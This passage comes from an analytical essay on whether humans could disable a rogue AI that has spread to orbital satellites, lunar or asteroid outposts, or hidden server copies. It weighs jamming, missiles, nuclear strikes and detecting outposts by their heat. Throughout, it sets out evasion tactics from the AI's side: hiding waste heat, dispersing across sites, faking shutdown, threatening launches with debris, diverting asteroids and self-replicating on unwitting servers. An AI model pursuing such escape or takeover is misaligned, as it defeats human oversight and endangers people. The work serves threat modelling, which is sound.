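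An AI could slow the fall by turning its satellites edge-on to the air, as Forethought suggests for solar storms. Many orbital data centres would already fly that way, because in an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night, panels that face the Sun are edge-on to the direction of travel.

If the satellites in a fleet at 550 km had thrusters that lasted five years, and then took another five years to fall out of orbit, the fleet would be gone about ten years after the last launch. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 60% of its chips would have stopped working by then. Humans could therefore outlast such a fleet by waiting, but the AI would have years in which to act.

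In higher orbits, drag no longer limits how long a satellite can operate. A satellite at 1,000 km would stay up far longer than any computer could last, although radiation there might damage its chips within a year or two. In geostationary orbit, the AI would avoid drag and the worst of the proton belt. Its satellite would still need propellant to hold its position, but would drift rather than fall if it ran out. If people refused to resupply an outpost there, it could keep running until its equipment failed.

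### Cutting the AI off

An AI in orbit can affect Earth only by sending signals, unless it uses its satellites as weapons. If people cut its links to the ground, it could keep computing but could no longer hire anyone, break into other computers or send down a copy of itself. Operators can cut some of these links without touching a satellite. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes how Ukraine's government worked with SpaceX to stop Russian troops from using Starlink.

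Operators could do this because they controlled the network. If an AI controlled it, people would have to shut down the ground stations themselves in every country that had one, and they might miss some. An accomplice with a suitable antenna could receive the AI's signals from a rooftop, and a narrow faction would have plenty of accomplices.

Hackers can attack the same links from the ground. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. Such attacks have become common, but most hackers probably face human defenders, and an AI capable of taking over a constellation might be much harder to surprise.

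Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. A jammer can target a receiver on the ground or, to affect more users, the satellite's own receiver. The United States has deployed a mobile system that jams the receivers on geostationary communications satellites, and Russia can probably jam satellites' receivers over wide areas from fixed stations, according to *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) by the Secure World Foundation, an American organization that promotes peaceful uses of space.

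Starlink shows how well a determined operator can resist jamming. Russia jammed Starlink terminals in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely restored service with software that switched frequencies. Iran's 2026 campaign, which combined jamming with false navigation signals, was more effective. At its height, more than 80% of data was lost. SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas but, by Forethought's account, never fully restored service.

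These attacks disrupted a service on the ground but left the satellites working. Against a rogue AI, jamming would have to continue for as long as the AI survived, because the link would recover once the jamming stopped. Laser links between satellites would be largely immune to jamming, so the AI could use them to route data to a part of the world where nobody was jamming. Jamming could also block human commands to shut the satellites down.

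### Approaching satellites and burning their electronics

A spacecraft that can inspect or repair a satellite can usually also damage it or push it out of position. In 2022, China's SJ-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a disposal orbit above the geostationary belt. Samson and Brett report that SJ-21 and another Chinese craft, SJ-25, docked repeatedly in 2025 and probably transferred fuel. Three Russian satellites in low orbit came within a kilometre of other spacecraft that year, according to the U.S. Space Force.

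A spacecraft that docks with a satellite and tows it away is the main physical threat to computers in geostationary orbit, where no country has demonstrated a missile strike. Towing need not create debris. China has towed a satellite, but that satellite took no evasive action. An AI could move its satellites, make them tumble so that docking became dangerous, or attack the visiting craft.

Close-approach craft would also need a long time to disable a whole fleet. If 100 craft each disabled one satellite a week, a fleet of 5,000 would take almost a year. Changing the plane of an orbit takes a lot of fuel, so craft can travel between satellites much more easily when the satellites share a plane. In the CSIS panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Clayton Swope identifies a shared plane as a stronger sign of danger than closeness alone. Many orbital data centres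 would follow the boundary between day and night, and an attacker could reach them more easily because this would put them in nearly the same plane.

Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves, which reach a target at the speed of light. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet that can blind the cameras of spy satellites, and China has several similar ground-based lasers. A blinded camera would hardly matter to an AI, since its computers don't need to see Earth. Damaging the computers or their solar panels would take far more power. The Space Force thinks China could have lasers able to damage a satellite's structure by the second half of the 2020s. Forethought cites an American intelligence assessment that China is also working on microwave weapons to disable electronics.

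If those weapons worked at a useful range, people could attack satellites in low orbit repeatedly without creating much debris. No public evidence shows that any country can do this yet. A laser beam also spreads with distance, so a weapon that could damage a satellite at 500 km might do nothing to one in geostationary orbit.

### Missiles and debris

Missiles have a clearer record. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own, and the interceptors they use or could adapt are closely related to defences against ballistic missiles. A satellite is often the easier target, because its path is known in advance and it rarely has decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives a rough rule for how high a missile could carry an interceptor:

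greatest altitude ≈ greatest range ÷ 2

A missile with a range of 2,000 km could reach an altitude of about 1,000 km. China destroyed a satellite at about 865 km in 2007, and a Chinese military magazine claims that a newer system, the HQ-29, can reach 2,000 km. Nearly all existing missile-defence interceptors fall far short of geostationary orbit. China launched an object to about 30,000 km in 2013, which suggests that it might develop a weapon with that reach, but there is no public evidence that one is in service.

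A direct hit would almost certainly disable the computers, but it would also produce thousands of fast-moving fragments. The 2007 test left more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and some will stay in orbit for centuries. In 2008, the United States destroyed a failing spy satellite at an altitude of about 240 km. Trackers catalogued about 175 pieces, and the last one fell within 20 months. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all such tests, with 2,773 of them still in orbit.

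Each of these tests involved one satellite. Russia's 2021 test at about 480 km created 1,500 trackable pieces from a satellite weighing roughly 1.75 tonnes. At that rate, 100 strikes would create 150,000 pieces, about five times the number of objects now tracked in low orbit. Much of this debris would fall within several years if the strikes were at 550 km, but at 1,000 km it could endanger satellites for more than a thousand years.

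Debris would also threaten the AI's remaining satellites. Some would have to manoeuvre to avoid it, using propellant they couldn't replace, and would fall sooner. Others would collide with pieces too small to track. Attackers might therefore need fewer missiles than the fleet has satellites, but they couldn't control whose satellites the fragments hit.

### What it would cost to destroy a fleet

Forethought puts the cost of an interceptor at tens of millions of dollars and that of replacing a satellite at a few million. If an interceptor costs $30 million and a satellite $2 million, the attacker spends 15 times as much as the owner loses. To destroy every satellite in a fleet, the attacker needs on average

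interceptors = satellites ÷ share of shots that hit

Destroying 5,000 satellites worth $10 billion would take about 5,560 interceptors at a 90% hit rate and cost $167 billion. The United States has only about 44 of its largest ground-based interceptors and a few hundred smaller ones that can reach the lowest orbits. Destroying part of the fleet could be enough to disrupt an internet service, but an attacker might have to destroy nearly all of it to stop a rogue AI, because any satellite or small group with enough processors could hold a working copy.

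The $2 million figure is probably too low for orbital data centres. Forethought's own example of a data-centre satellite carries about $9 million of chips. If the whole satellite cost $12 million, one interceptor would cost the attacker 2.5 times what the owner lost. A cheaper weapon would lower that ratio. Golden Dome, a missile-defence system the United States is developing, may include orbital interceptors, which Secure World Foundation says could also attack satellites.

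The rate of replacement launches matters more than the price of an interceptor or a satellite. If the owner could launch 2,500 satellites a year, as SpaceX did for Starlink in 2025, people would have to destroy about seven a day to keep pace, using roughly $83 billion of interceptors a year. The owner would spend about $5 billion a year on replacements at $2 million each, plus the cost of launching them. A small faction that controlled factories and launch sites could keep replacing satellites for longer than its opponents could keep destroying them.

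A rogue AI without launch sites could not replace lost satellites. If its 5,000 satellites lasted five years and were of mixed ages, about 1,000 would stop working each year without being attacked. Destroying 1,000 satellites with missiles would cost about $33 billion. People could save their interceptors for satellites in higher orbits or those doing the most harm.

The comparison of costs then matters less, because the goal would be to stop the AI, not to bankrupt its owner. A government that believed the AI might take over the world would be willing to spend $30 million to destroy a $2 million satellite, but it would have more trouble getting enough interceptors than paying for them.

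### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear weapon could damage a whole fleet at once. On 9 July 1962, in the Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. Electrons from the explosion became trapped in Earth's magnetic field and formed a radiation belt that lasted long after the blast. At least six satellites failed: four American, one British and one Soviet. One of them, Telstar 1, had launched the day after the explosion. The next year, all three countries agreed to a treaty banning nuclear explosions in space.

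Low orbits now contain thousands of working satellites. Garretson (2026) warns in *Resilience from Above* that one explosion could disable nearly all of them within a week, though elsewhere in the article he says it might take a month. Between 10,000 and more than a million dead objects could then start colliding, depending on how many satellites were in orbit. Radiation might remain too strong for new satellites to survive for about a year and a half, or for several months if experimental methods of clearing it worked.

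Garretson, a retired American Air Force officer, argues for large investments in space industry, and his timetable is among the more pessimistic. The damage would depend on the size and location of the explosion and on each satellite's shielding. Google's Trillium chip survived 15 krad without permanent failure, so the explosion would have to deliver more than 2 krad a day through the shielding to exceed that dose within a week. Solar panels would be more vulnerable because they can't be covered with thick aluminium, so a satellite might lose power before its computers failed.

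An AI that expected such an attack could protect its satellites better than most companies protect theirs. The explosion might then destroy weather, navigation-support and communications satellites in low orbit while leaving some of the AI's computers working. Satellites in geostationary orbit would probably be safer from an explosion at low altitude. The AI might also have copies on the ground, which the attack would not remove.

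The Space Force says Russia is developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon. The Outer Space Treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Any country with a nuclear bomb and a suitable missile could attack satellites without first putting the bomb in orbit. Garretson suggests that North Korea might be more willing than most to do this because it has little in orbit to lose.

As a defence, he proposes building satellites from lunar or asteroid material, so that the United States could replace lost satellites even if an enemy destroyed its launch sites. This would make nuclear blackmail less effective. But if a rogue AI in Earth orbit gained control of the factories that make these satellites and no longer needed launches from Earth, people's strongest advantage over it would weaken.

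### Whether governments would act in time

Drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Moving data centres into orbit has some appeal for companies that worry about war, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that they can't escape such conflicts that way, because armies already rely on satellites and have reason to interfere with those of their enemies. An attack in orbit could also disable satellites with no connection to the conflict, or lead a government to think that a wider attack on its satellites had begun.

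Hostile states would have the clearest military reason to attack AI satellites if a narrow faction used them to direct its army. Russia has already said that commercial satellites that help Ukraine's army may be legitimate targets. But attacking a faction's satellites could start a war with the country that the faction controlled, which gives other governments a reason for restraint.

No country has ever used a missile to destroy another country's satellite. Secure World Foundation says that militaries use only non-destructive measures against satellites in current conflicts. The United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive missile tests against satellites, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on other countries to do the same. China and Russia were among nine countries that voted against the resolution, while India and eight others abstained. The pledge covers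 only tests, so the United States could still attack a satellite in an emergency without breaking it. However, the Federation of American Scientists says that an attack on another state's satellite would clearly be a use of force under international law.

The countries best able to attack satellites also have a lot to lose. The United States depends more on space for its military aims than China does, according to the Center for Global Security Research (2025), a policy centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. China is putting more effort into weapons that disable satellites without breaking them apart, and it will have more to lose from debris as its satellite constellations grow.

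Most governments would probably accept a launch ban or a loss of service much more readily than a field of debris. They might fire a few missiles at satellites in very low orbits, where most fragments would fall back into the atmosphere within months. Leaders would plausibly set off a nuclear explosion only if they thought the alternative was a greater disaster. By the time they were convinced, the AI might already have sent copies of itself elsewhere.

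The 2008 American strike gives some idea of how quickly a government can act. The Navy spent several weeks preparing its missiles and hit the satellite within a week of the public announcement. The satellite was broken and about to fall with toxic fuel aboard, and because the United States owned it, officials didn't have to worry about destroying another government's property. A dispute over whether another country's AI had gone rogue could take much longer, especially if the owner insisted that its satellites had a software fault.

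The Lowy Institute recommends direct channels between governments, cloud companies and satellite operators so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. They would also help people decide whether an AI was out of control. Even with these channels, no government could investigate, consult its allies and launch a missile in the 13 minutes the AI might need to send its weights to the ground. People would have a better chance of stopping the AI if operators had permission to cut its links at the first serious sign of trouble, before anyone had proved that it was rogue.

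## Whether humans could destroy an outpost on the Moon or an asteroid

Several countries have weapons that can reach satellites in low Earth orbit, but none is known to have built one that can reach the Moon or an asteroid. To destroy an outpost there, people would have to find it, get a weapon to it, hit every part that could keep the AI running, and check that nothing had survived.

### Finding an outpost by its heat

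People would probably know where to look, because they could track the launch of a heavy seed. If they had missed the launch, or the outpost had spread since, they could look for its heat. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019), written for astronomers who search for alien industry, points out that even more efficient computers turn all their power into heat, so using them wouldn't hide the outpost.

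How much this heat would stand out depends on the asteroid. Ignoring the small share of sunlight that it reflects, an asteroid absorbs

sunlight per m² × π × radius²

and gives off the same amount as infrared radiation. For an asteroid 1 km across at Earth's distance from the Sun, this is 1,361 × π × 500², or about 1.07 GW. An outpost giving off 1 GW would roughly double the asteroid's heat. At 2.7 times that distance, in the main belt, the same asteroid absorbs only about 0.15 GW, so the outpost would outshine it about sevenfold.

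| Asteroid | Heat from sunlight | Added by a 1 MW outpost | Added by a 1 GW outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km across, at Earth's distance | 1.07 GW | 0.09% | 94% |
| 1 km across, at 2.7 times that distance | 0.15 GW | 0.7% | 680% |
| 100 m across, at Earth's distance | 10.7 MW | 9% | 94 times the asteroid's own heat |
| 100 m across, at 2.7 times that distance | 1.5 MW | 68% | 680 times the asteroid's own heat |

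An outpost on a 1 km asteroid could run nearly 3,000 H100 cards on one megawatt, and nobody would notice the heat. According to *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023), NASA's planned infrared telescope for finding asteroids should measure the brightness of bright objects to within 7%. The outpost would add less than 1% to the asteroid's brightness, which often varies by more than that as an asteroid spins.

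Astronomers could misread even a large excess of heat, because they often use an asteroid's heat to estimate its size. If its heat doubled, the asteroid would seem about 1.4 times as wide and half as reflective, so it could pass for an ordinary dark asteroid. A sevenfold excess would be much harder to explain, because an asteroid that reflected 5% of sunlight would seem to reflect about 0.6%, far less than ordinary asteroids do. Radiators at 20°C would also be more than 100°C warmer than rock in the main belt.

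These figures assume the outpost gives off only the heat from its computers. With solar panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity, 1 GW of computing would produce more than 3 GW of heat, mostly from the panels. An outpost could store heat in the rock for a while, but 1 GW would warm a 1 km asteroid by nearly 40°C a year, even if pipes spread the heat evenly.

Infrared telescopes trade sensitivity against how much sky they can search. At the sensitivity Mainzer and colleagues give for their telescope, it could detect a room-temperature radiator emitting 1 MW from roughly 20 to 30 million km away, or one emitting 1 GW from more than 600 million km, which covers most of the main belt. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) is far more sensitive. *JWST sighting of decameter main-belt asteroids and view on meteorite sources* (2025) reports 139 new asteroids, some only tens of metres across,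 and a detection limit low enough to pick up the 1 MW radiator anywhere in the belt. But JWST's infrared camera sees an area of sky less than a hundredth the size of the full Moon, so somebody would have to point it at the right spot. Even then, the radiator might be mistaken for a small asteroid until somebody measured its temperature.

Asteroid catalogues are also incomplete. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) estimates that about 38% of near-Earth asteroids more than 140 m across were known at the end of 2022. NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope, due for launch in September 2027 under the 2023 schedule, would find about 66% in five years. About a quarter would still be unknown after counting those that other surveys have already found. The telescope can't look closer than 45° to the Sun, so it couldn't see an asteroid sharing Earth's orbit whenever the asteroid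 was more than a quarter of the way round from Earth.

Mining might also reveal an outpost. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests looking for unusual infrared from active mines and for the marks that old mines leave on the surface. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists the same infrared signal among possible signs of industry around other stars. A legitimate company's mine would also produce this signal, so the infrared alone would not show that a rogue AI was responsible.

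The Moon would be a much worse hiding place. A NASA spacecraft in lunar orbit can photograph details about half a metre across and map surface temperatures. A warm radiator would be especially obvious in one of the dark polar craters that contain ice.

### Getting there

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) is the best guide to how long a strike would take. NASA began preliminary design in mid-2017, launched the spacecraft on 24 November 2021, and crashed it into Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is 151 m across and orbits the larger asteroid Didymos. The flight took ten months, and the whole project took more than five years. NASA had timed the impact for when the pair was only about 11 million km from Earth.

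*Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst et al., 2023) reports that the DART spacecraft hit its target, Dimorphos, without needing an earlier mission to scout it. DART's camera detected Didymos, the asteroid that Dimorphos orbits, 61 days before impact. Engineers on Earth used the camera's pictures to steer until four hours before impact, when onboard software took over. The software detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and began steering towards it 50 minutes before impact. DART hit within 25 m of Dimorphos's centre, at 6.14 km/s.

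An outpost made up of free-flying spacecraft could dodge an attack, which an asteroid can't do. If a spacecraft changed its speed by 1 m/s a day before the strike, it would be 86 km from where the attackers expected it. An interceptor could correct for this if it detected the move in time and had enough fuel. To escape, computers on an asteroid would have to leave behind their shielding and probably much of their power supply.

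The Moon is three to five days away, so a weapon that was ready to launch could reach it within a week. A flight to the main belt takes 1 to 1.6 years, and Earth lines up with a typical asteroid there only about once every 15 months. Missing a launch window could more than double the delay. Attackers have an advantage over anyone setting up an outpost because they don't have to slow down on arrival.

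Mainzer and colleagues say that deflecting an asteroid less than 1 km across with an impact typically requires 5 to 50 years of warning. Most of that time is needed for a tiny change in the asteroid's speed to add up to a safe miss. An attack on an outpost would do its damage on impact, so most of the delay would come from preparation and travel.

### How much a strike could destroy

DART weighed 579 kg and struck the asteroid Dimorphos with 10.94 gigajoules of energy, equal to about 2.6 tonnes of TNT. When Europe's Hera spacecraft arrived to inspect the damage in November 2026, it found one face of Dimorphos flattened into a crater as wide as the asteroid, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Dimorphos was tumbling, and hundreds of boulders were orbiting it and its companion asteroid, Didymos. But the boulder fields away from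 the crater looked the same as before the impact.

DART would almost certainly have destroyed an outpost on the side it hit. Computers on the far side might have survived, although the tumbling could have turned their solar panels away from the Sun and their antennas away from Earth. On a 1 km asteroid, a crater 150 m across would cover less than 1% of the surface. Covering the whole surface would take nearly 180 such impacts, even with no overlap, and the larger asteroid's stronger gravity would probably make each crater smaller. The 180 spacecraft would weigh only about 100 tonnes in total, but humans would have to build and guide each one.

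The Moon's gravity limits the size of an impact crater even more. In 2009, NASA crashed a rocket stage weighing about 2.3 tonnes into a polar crater at 2.5 km/s, with about two-thirds of DART's energy. The impact left a hole only about 25 to 30 m across.

| Weapon | Mass at the target | Energy | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket stage on the Moon, 2009 | 2.3 tonnes | 7 GJ | 1.7 tonnes |
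| DART, 2022 | 0.58 tonnes | 10.94 GJ | 2.6 tonnes |
| Impactor launched by one Starship, at DART's speed | 60 tonnes | 1,100 GJ | 270 tonnes |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | About 1 tonne | 4.2 million GJ | 1 million tonnes |

The Starship figure assumes 150 tonnes in low Earth orbit and an easily reached asteroid, and counts the empty tanks and engine as part of the impactor.

A nuclear bomb can carry far more energy per tonne than any impactor, but only some of that energy would go into the target. The Moon and the asteroids have no air to carry a blast wave, so the damage would come from radiation, flying rock and shock waves through the ground. The bomb would have to explode before it hit the surface. At DART's speed, a timing error of one thousandth of a second would shift the explosion by 6 m.

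Studies of asteroid defence suggest that a nuclear bomb would be much more effective against an asteroid than an impactor. NASA told Congress in 2007 that nuclear explosions near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times as effective at deflecting it as the non-nuclear methods the agency had examined. In 2021, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California simulated a one-megaton bomb breaking up an asteroid 100 m across. They were studying how to protect Earth, but such an explosion would probably also destroy most computers on or inside the asteroid. An outpost on an asteroid several kilometres wide would be much safer. A nuclear strike would break the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in space, unless governments agreed to an exception.

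An outpost could protect its computers from most impacts by burying them. They would have to be deeper than the few metres needed to block radiation. A crater is typically about a fifth as deep as it is wide, so even the 2009 impact on the Moon could have dug down 5 m or more. The Moon also has caves that could shelter the computers, at least one of them more than 100 m down. But radiators and solar panels have to stay on the surface, and attackers might need to destroy only those. Without cooling, the computers would have to shut down within minutes. Robots could replace the panels if they had spares, so the attackers might have to keep striking until the spares ran out.

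The outpost could also spread its computers over many sites. If attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently, then

chance of destroying every site = (chance of destroying one site)^(number of sites)

If people had a 90% chance of destroying each site, they would have a 35% chance of destroying all of ten sites, but only a 0.5% chance of destroying all of fifty. Using three weapons per site, each with the same 90% chance, would raise the chance of destroying all fifty to 95%. But more weapons wouldn't help against sites that people hadn't found. If each site had a 5% chance of staying hidden, the chance of finding all fifty would be only 8%. Dispersal would also create problems for the AI, because each site would need its own power, cooling and robots, and a model spread across distant sites would run very slowly.

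### Checking that nothing survived

A small companion spacecraft photographed DART's impact within minutes, and telescopes soon measured the change in Dimorphos's orbit, which had been hard to predict. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) found that the impact shortened each orbit by 33 minutes. The spacecraft's momentum alone should have shortened it by about 7 minutes, but debris flying off the asteroid added a much larger push.

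The debris cloud from DART's impact was a poor guide to the strength of the strike. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the cloud's motion and found that particles less than 3 cm in radius made up nearly all of its visible area. Most of the extra push came from material moving faster than 1 m/s, which made up only 4% of the mass. People who saw a bright cloud rising from an outpost would therefore know they had hit something, but not how much damage they had done.

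The first close look at the crater came more than four years after the impact. Hera's early pictures from about 32 km away show details roughly 3 m across, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). A rack of computers in a shaft would not show up. Attackers could save years by sending an inspection craft along with the weapon, but the inspection craft would have to slow down and stay, which takes much more propellant than a collision.

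People could also watch whether the asteroid cooled. Cooling would be good evidence that the outpost had stopped working, but the AI could produce the same effect by switching its computers off for a few years. To be confident, people would have to keep a spacecraft there or send robots to dig.

### Growth during the delay

An outpost that can make more of itself keeps growing while people prepare a strike and wait for it to arrive. Its size on arrival is

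size when detected × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table starts with 100 tonnes of equipment, which doubles every four years in the slow case and every six months in the fast case. Both doubling times are assumptions, because nobody has built an outpost whose growth could be measured.

| Strike | Delay | Size on arrival, slow case | Size on arrival, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, with a weapon ready | 5 days | 100 tonnes | 102 tonnes |
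| Near-Earth asteroid, with a weapon ready | 10 months | 116 tonnes | 320 tonnes |
| Main belt, after a year of preparation | 2.5 years | 154 tonnes | 3,200 tonnes |
| Near-Earth asteroid, on DART's schedule | 5.25 years | 250 tonnes | 145,000 tonnes |

If the outpost sets up a new site for every 100 tonnes and people need three weapons per site, the main-belt strike would take about 5 weapons in the slow case and 96 in the fast one. On DART's schedule, it would take about 8 in the slow case and more than 4,000 in the fast one. People would also have to choose the number before launch, when they might not know how fast the outpost was growing.

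Keeping a weapon ready would shorten these times more than a faster rocket would. Against a near-Earth asteroid, it would save more than four years, while cutting the flight time to zero would save only ten months.

The fast case may exaggerate what attackers would face, because an outpost that still relied on chips from Earth could multiply its diggers and furnaces much more easily than its AI computers. People could also send weapons in several waves and adjust each wave using what they learned from the last. But if the outpost did double every six months, the second wave would have to be far bigger than the first.

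### Debris as a way to stop launches

An outpost would be safe from these attacks if it could stop rockets from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers whether filling low orbits with debris could do that. The worry is that a country or company would set up an independent base in space, then block everyone else from following and have the rest of the Solar System to itself. A rogue AI could try the same thing to keep weapons from reaching its outpost.

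The study estimates the risk to a rocket as

expected fatal collisions = dangerous fragments per m³ × area of the rocket × relative speed × time in the debris

A rocket bound for deep space passes through the crowded orbits in about eight minutes, so today only about one launch in two million would end in a collision. Even after a very severe chain reaction of satellite collisions, the study's pessimistic estimate is 0.25 fatal collisions per launch. At that rate, about 78% of rockets would get through, which would raise the cost per successful launch by 28%.

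Deliberately made debris would be more dangerous. With enough millimetre-sized pellets to cause an average of ten fatal collisions per launch, people would have to send about 15,000 rockets for an even chance of getting one through. The study estimates that this would take about 6,000 tonnes of debris, or 40 Starship flights, and that a hundred collisions per launch would take about 60,000 tonnes. Both masses seem to be ten times too low, because the study's formula gives 580 million kg for a hundred collisions, which is 580,000 tonnes rather than the 58,000 it reports. Ten collisions would therefore take nearly 400 flights. The estimates also assume that every pellet is the ideal size and that every hit destroys the rocket, so the mass actually needed could be 10 to 1,000 times higher.

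According to the study, deliberate debris matters much less for who controls space than its author first expected, mainly because rockets can be shielded. A thin outer sheet shatters a fast fragment and spreads its energy over the wall behind. If rockets faced an average of 100 fatal collisions each, shields that stopped 99% of those fragments would reduce the average to one, and more than a third of rockets would get through. For a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, such shielding might take about 10 tonnes of aluminium, or 75 tonnes if the outer sheet failed to break up the fragments. Larger rockets need less shielding relative to their size.

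It would also be hard to launch thousands of tonnes of pellets without anyone noticing, and other countries could attack the launch sites. An outpost on the Moon wouldn't have that problem, and lifting rock from there takes less than a tenth of the energy than from Earth. But the rock would fly past Earth unless something slowed it into a low orbit. Slowing it by skimming the upper atmosphere would take 10 to 20 passes over three to six months. Loose sand would mostly burn up or miss, so the outpost would need steerable spacecraft to carry it. That would give people months to respond, and a weapon that was ready could reach the Moon in days.

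Forethought's study leaves out other ways of stopping launches, including sabotage and weapons that hit rockets as they climb, and warns that these could work far better. Armed satellites would have the advantage of gravity, and the rockets they targeted would be large, fragile and easy to see. But the satellites would be within reach of weapons people already have for use in Earth orbit.

Debris would mainly damage satellites. An AI on the Moon could threaten to wreck nearly everything in low orbit, and that threat might lead governments to put off a strike even if their rockets could still get through the debris.

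### Striking back with rocks

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Because large impacts are so rare, they thought misuse of such a system might endanger people more than the asteroids it was meant to stop. An outpost that mined asteroids would already have much of the equipment needed to divert one.

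DART slowed Dimorphos by only 2.7 mm/s, as Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated. An outpost could push for months, by throwing pieces of the asteroid into space:

rock thrown = asteroid's mass × change in speed ÷ throwing speed

An asteroid 140 m across weighs about 2.9 million tonnes. To change its speed by 1 m/s, an outpost that threw rock at 1 km/s would have to throw 2,900 tonnes. A 1 MW power supply could provide the energy in 17 days if none were wasted, but robots that dug 12 tonnes a day would need eight months to dig the rock. After a year, the asteroid would be about 30,000 km from where it would otherwise have been. Mainzer and colleagues estimate that an impact by an asteroid this size would release roughly 200 megatons of energy.

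An outpost small enough to hide might have enough power to redirect an asteroid, but it would need an asteroid that was already going to pass close to Earth and would have to aim it very precisely. People track the larger near-Earth asteroids and would probably notice if one changed course. In the Livermore simulations, blowing up the 100 m asteroid two months before impact kept at least 99.9% of its mass from hitting Earth. That defence depends on having a bomb and a rocket ready, and Sagan and Ostro's warning applies to this equipment too, because a narrow faction that seized it could use it on an asteroid of its choosing.

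Rocks from the Moon would arrive sooner, within days. Earth's gravity would speed them up to about 11 km/s, so a 1,000-tonne rock would carry as much energy as 14,000 tonnes of TNT, close to the yield of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. But the atmosphere would break up most rocks of that size. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 had about thirty times as much energy and killed nobody, though it injured well over a thousand people. An outpost would have to build a very large launcher to do serious damage this way, and the launcher would be an easy target.

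These threats could start a conflict sooner. People would want to strike before the outpost had finished a launcher or moved an asteroid. An AI that expected this would want to act first, unless it had other sites that could survive and retaliate. A narrow faction would have less use for asteroids, since a poorly aimed one could hit its own country.

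## How hiding on Earth compares with leaving it

People could attack an outpost on an asteroid as hard as their weapons allowed, because nobody nearby would be harmed. An AI copy on Earth would be much easier to destroy, since somebody could switch off the server running it, but they would first have to find that server. A rogue AI choosing between the two would have to compare the risk of discovery on Earth with the risk that its equipment in space would fail, or a weapon would arrive, before the outpost could support itself.

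### What hiding requires

One copy doesn't need much computing power. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each could run the model, using roughly 20 kilowatts. If the world has 10 million comparable processors, those 16 are fewer than two in every million. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI might learn to run much smaller and more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

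A hidden copy would also get free maintenance, because server owners pay for electricity and replace failed chips regardless of what is running on their machines. The copy would therefore depend on people far more than a self-sufficient outpost would, but those people wouldn't know they were supporting it. They could also stop by accident, for example by retiring an old server.

Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to copy itself onto computers around the world and coordinate what the copies do (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, set out this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). To spread, the AI would need money or a way to steal computing power.

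Whether the copies multiply depends on how fast they can pay for new ones and how fast people find them. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the two servers cost about $350,000 a year. A copy that earned $1.05 million a year could pay for itself and two more.

The formula for Moravec's robot factories applies here too, with b as the number of new copies each copy adds per year and d as the yearly rate at which people remove them. If an AI starts with 100 copies and b is 2, it will have about 2,000 copies after three years if each lasts a year on average before somebody removes it (d = 1). If each lasts only four months on average (d = 3), about five will be left. These numbers are invented, but they show that people could stop the spread by removing copies faster than the AI replaced them, even if they didn't find every copy quickly.

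Some jobs, such as repairing a machine or signing for a delivery, would also need a person or a robot. An AI could hire people who didn't know whom they were working for, but any of them might become suspicious and tell somebody.

An AI hiding on Earth is much more likely to be discovered if it tries to grow. An idle copy is hard to find but achieves nothing beyond survival, while one that earns money, hires people and rents servers leaves records of these activities.

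Having many copies would still help an AI hiding on Earth, just as having many sites would help an outpost, and each extra copy on Earth needs only a couple of servers. If searchers had a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would have a 37% chance of finding all of 100, but only about a 0.004% chance of finding all of 1,000. This assumes that searches succeed or fail independently, which favors the AI. The copies would be the same software behaving in much the same way, so whatever gave one away might expose hundreds.

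### How well current models can copy themselves

The best measurements come from RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate skills an AI would need. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and staying there, the skills that hiding depends on most.

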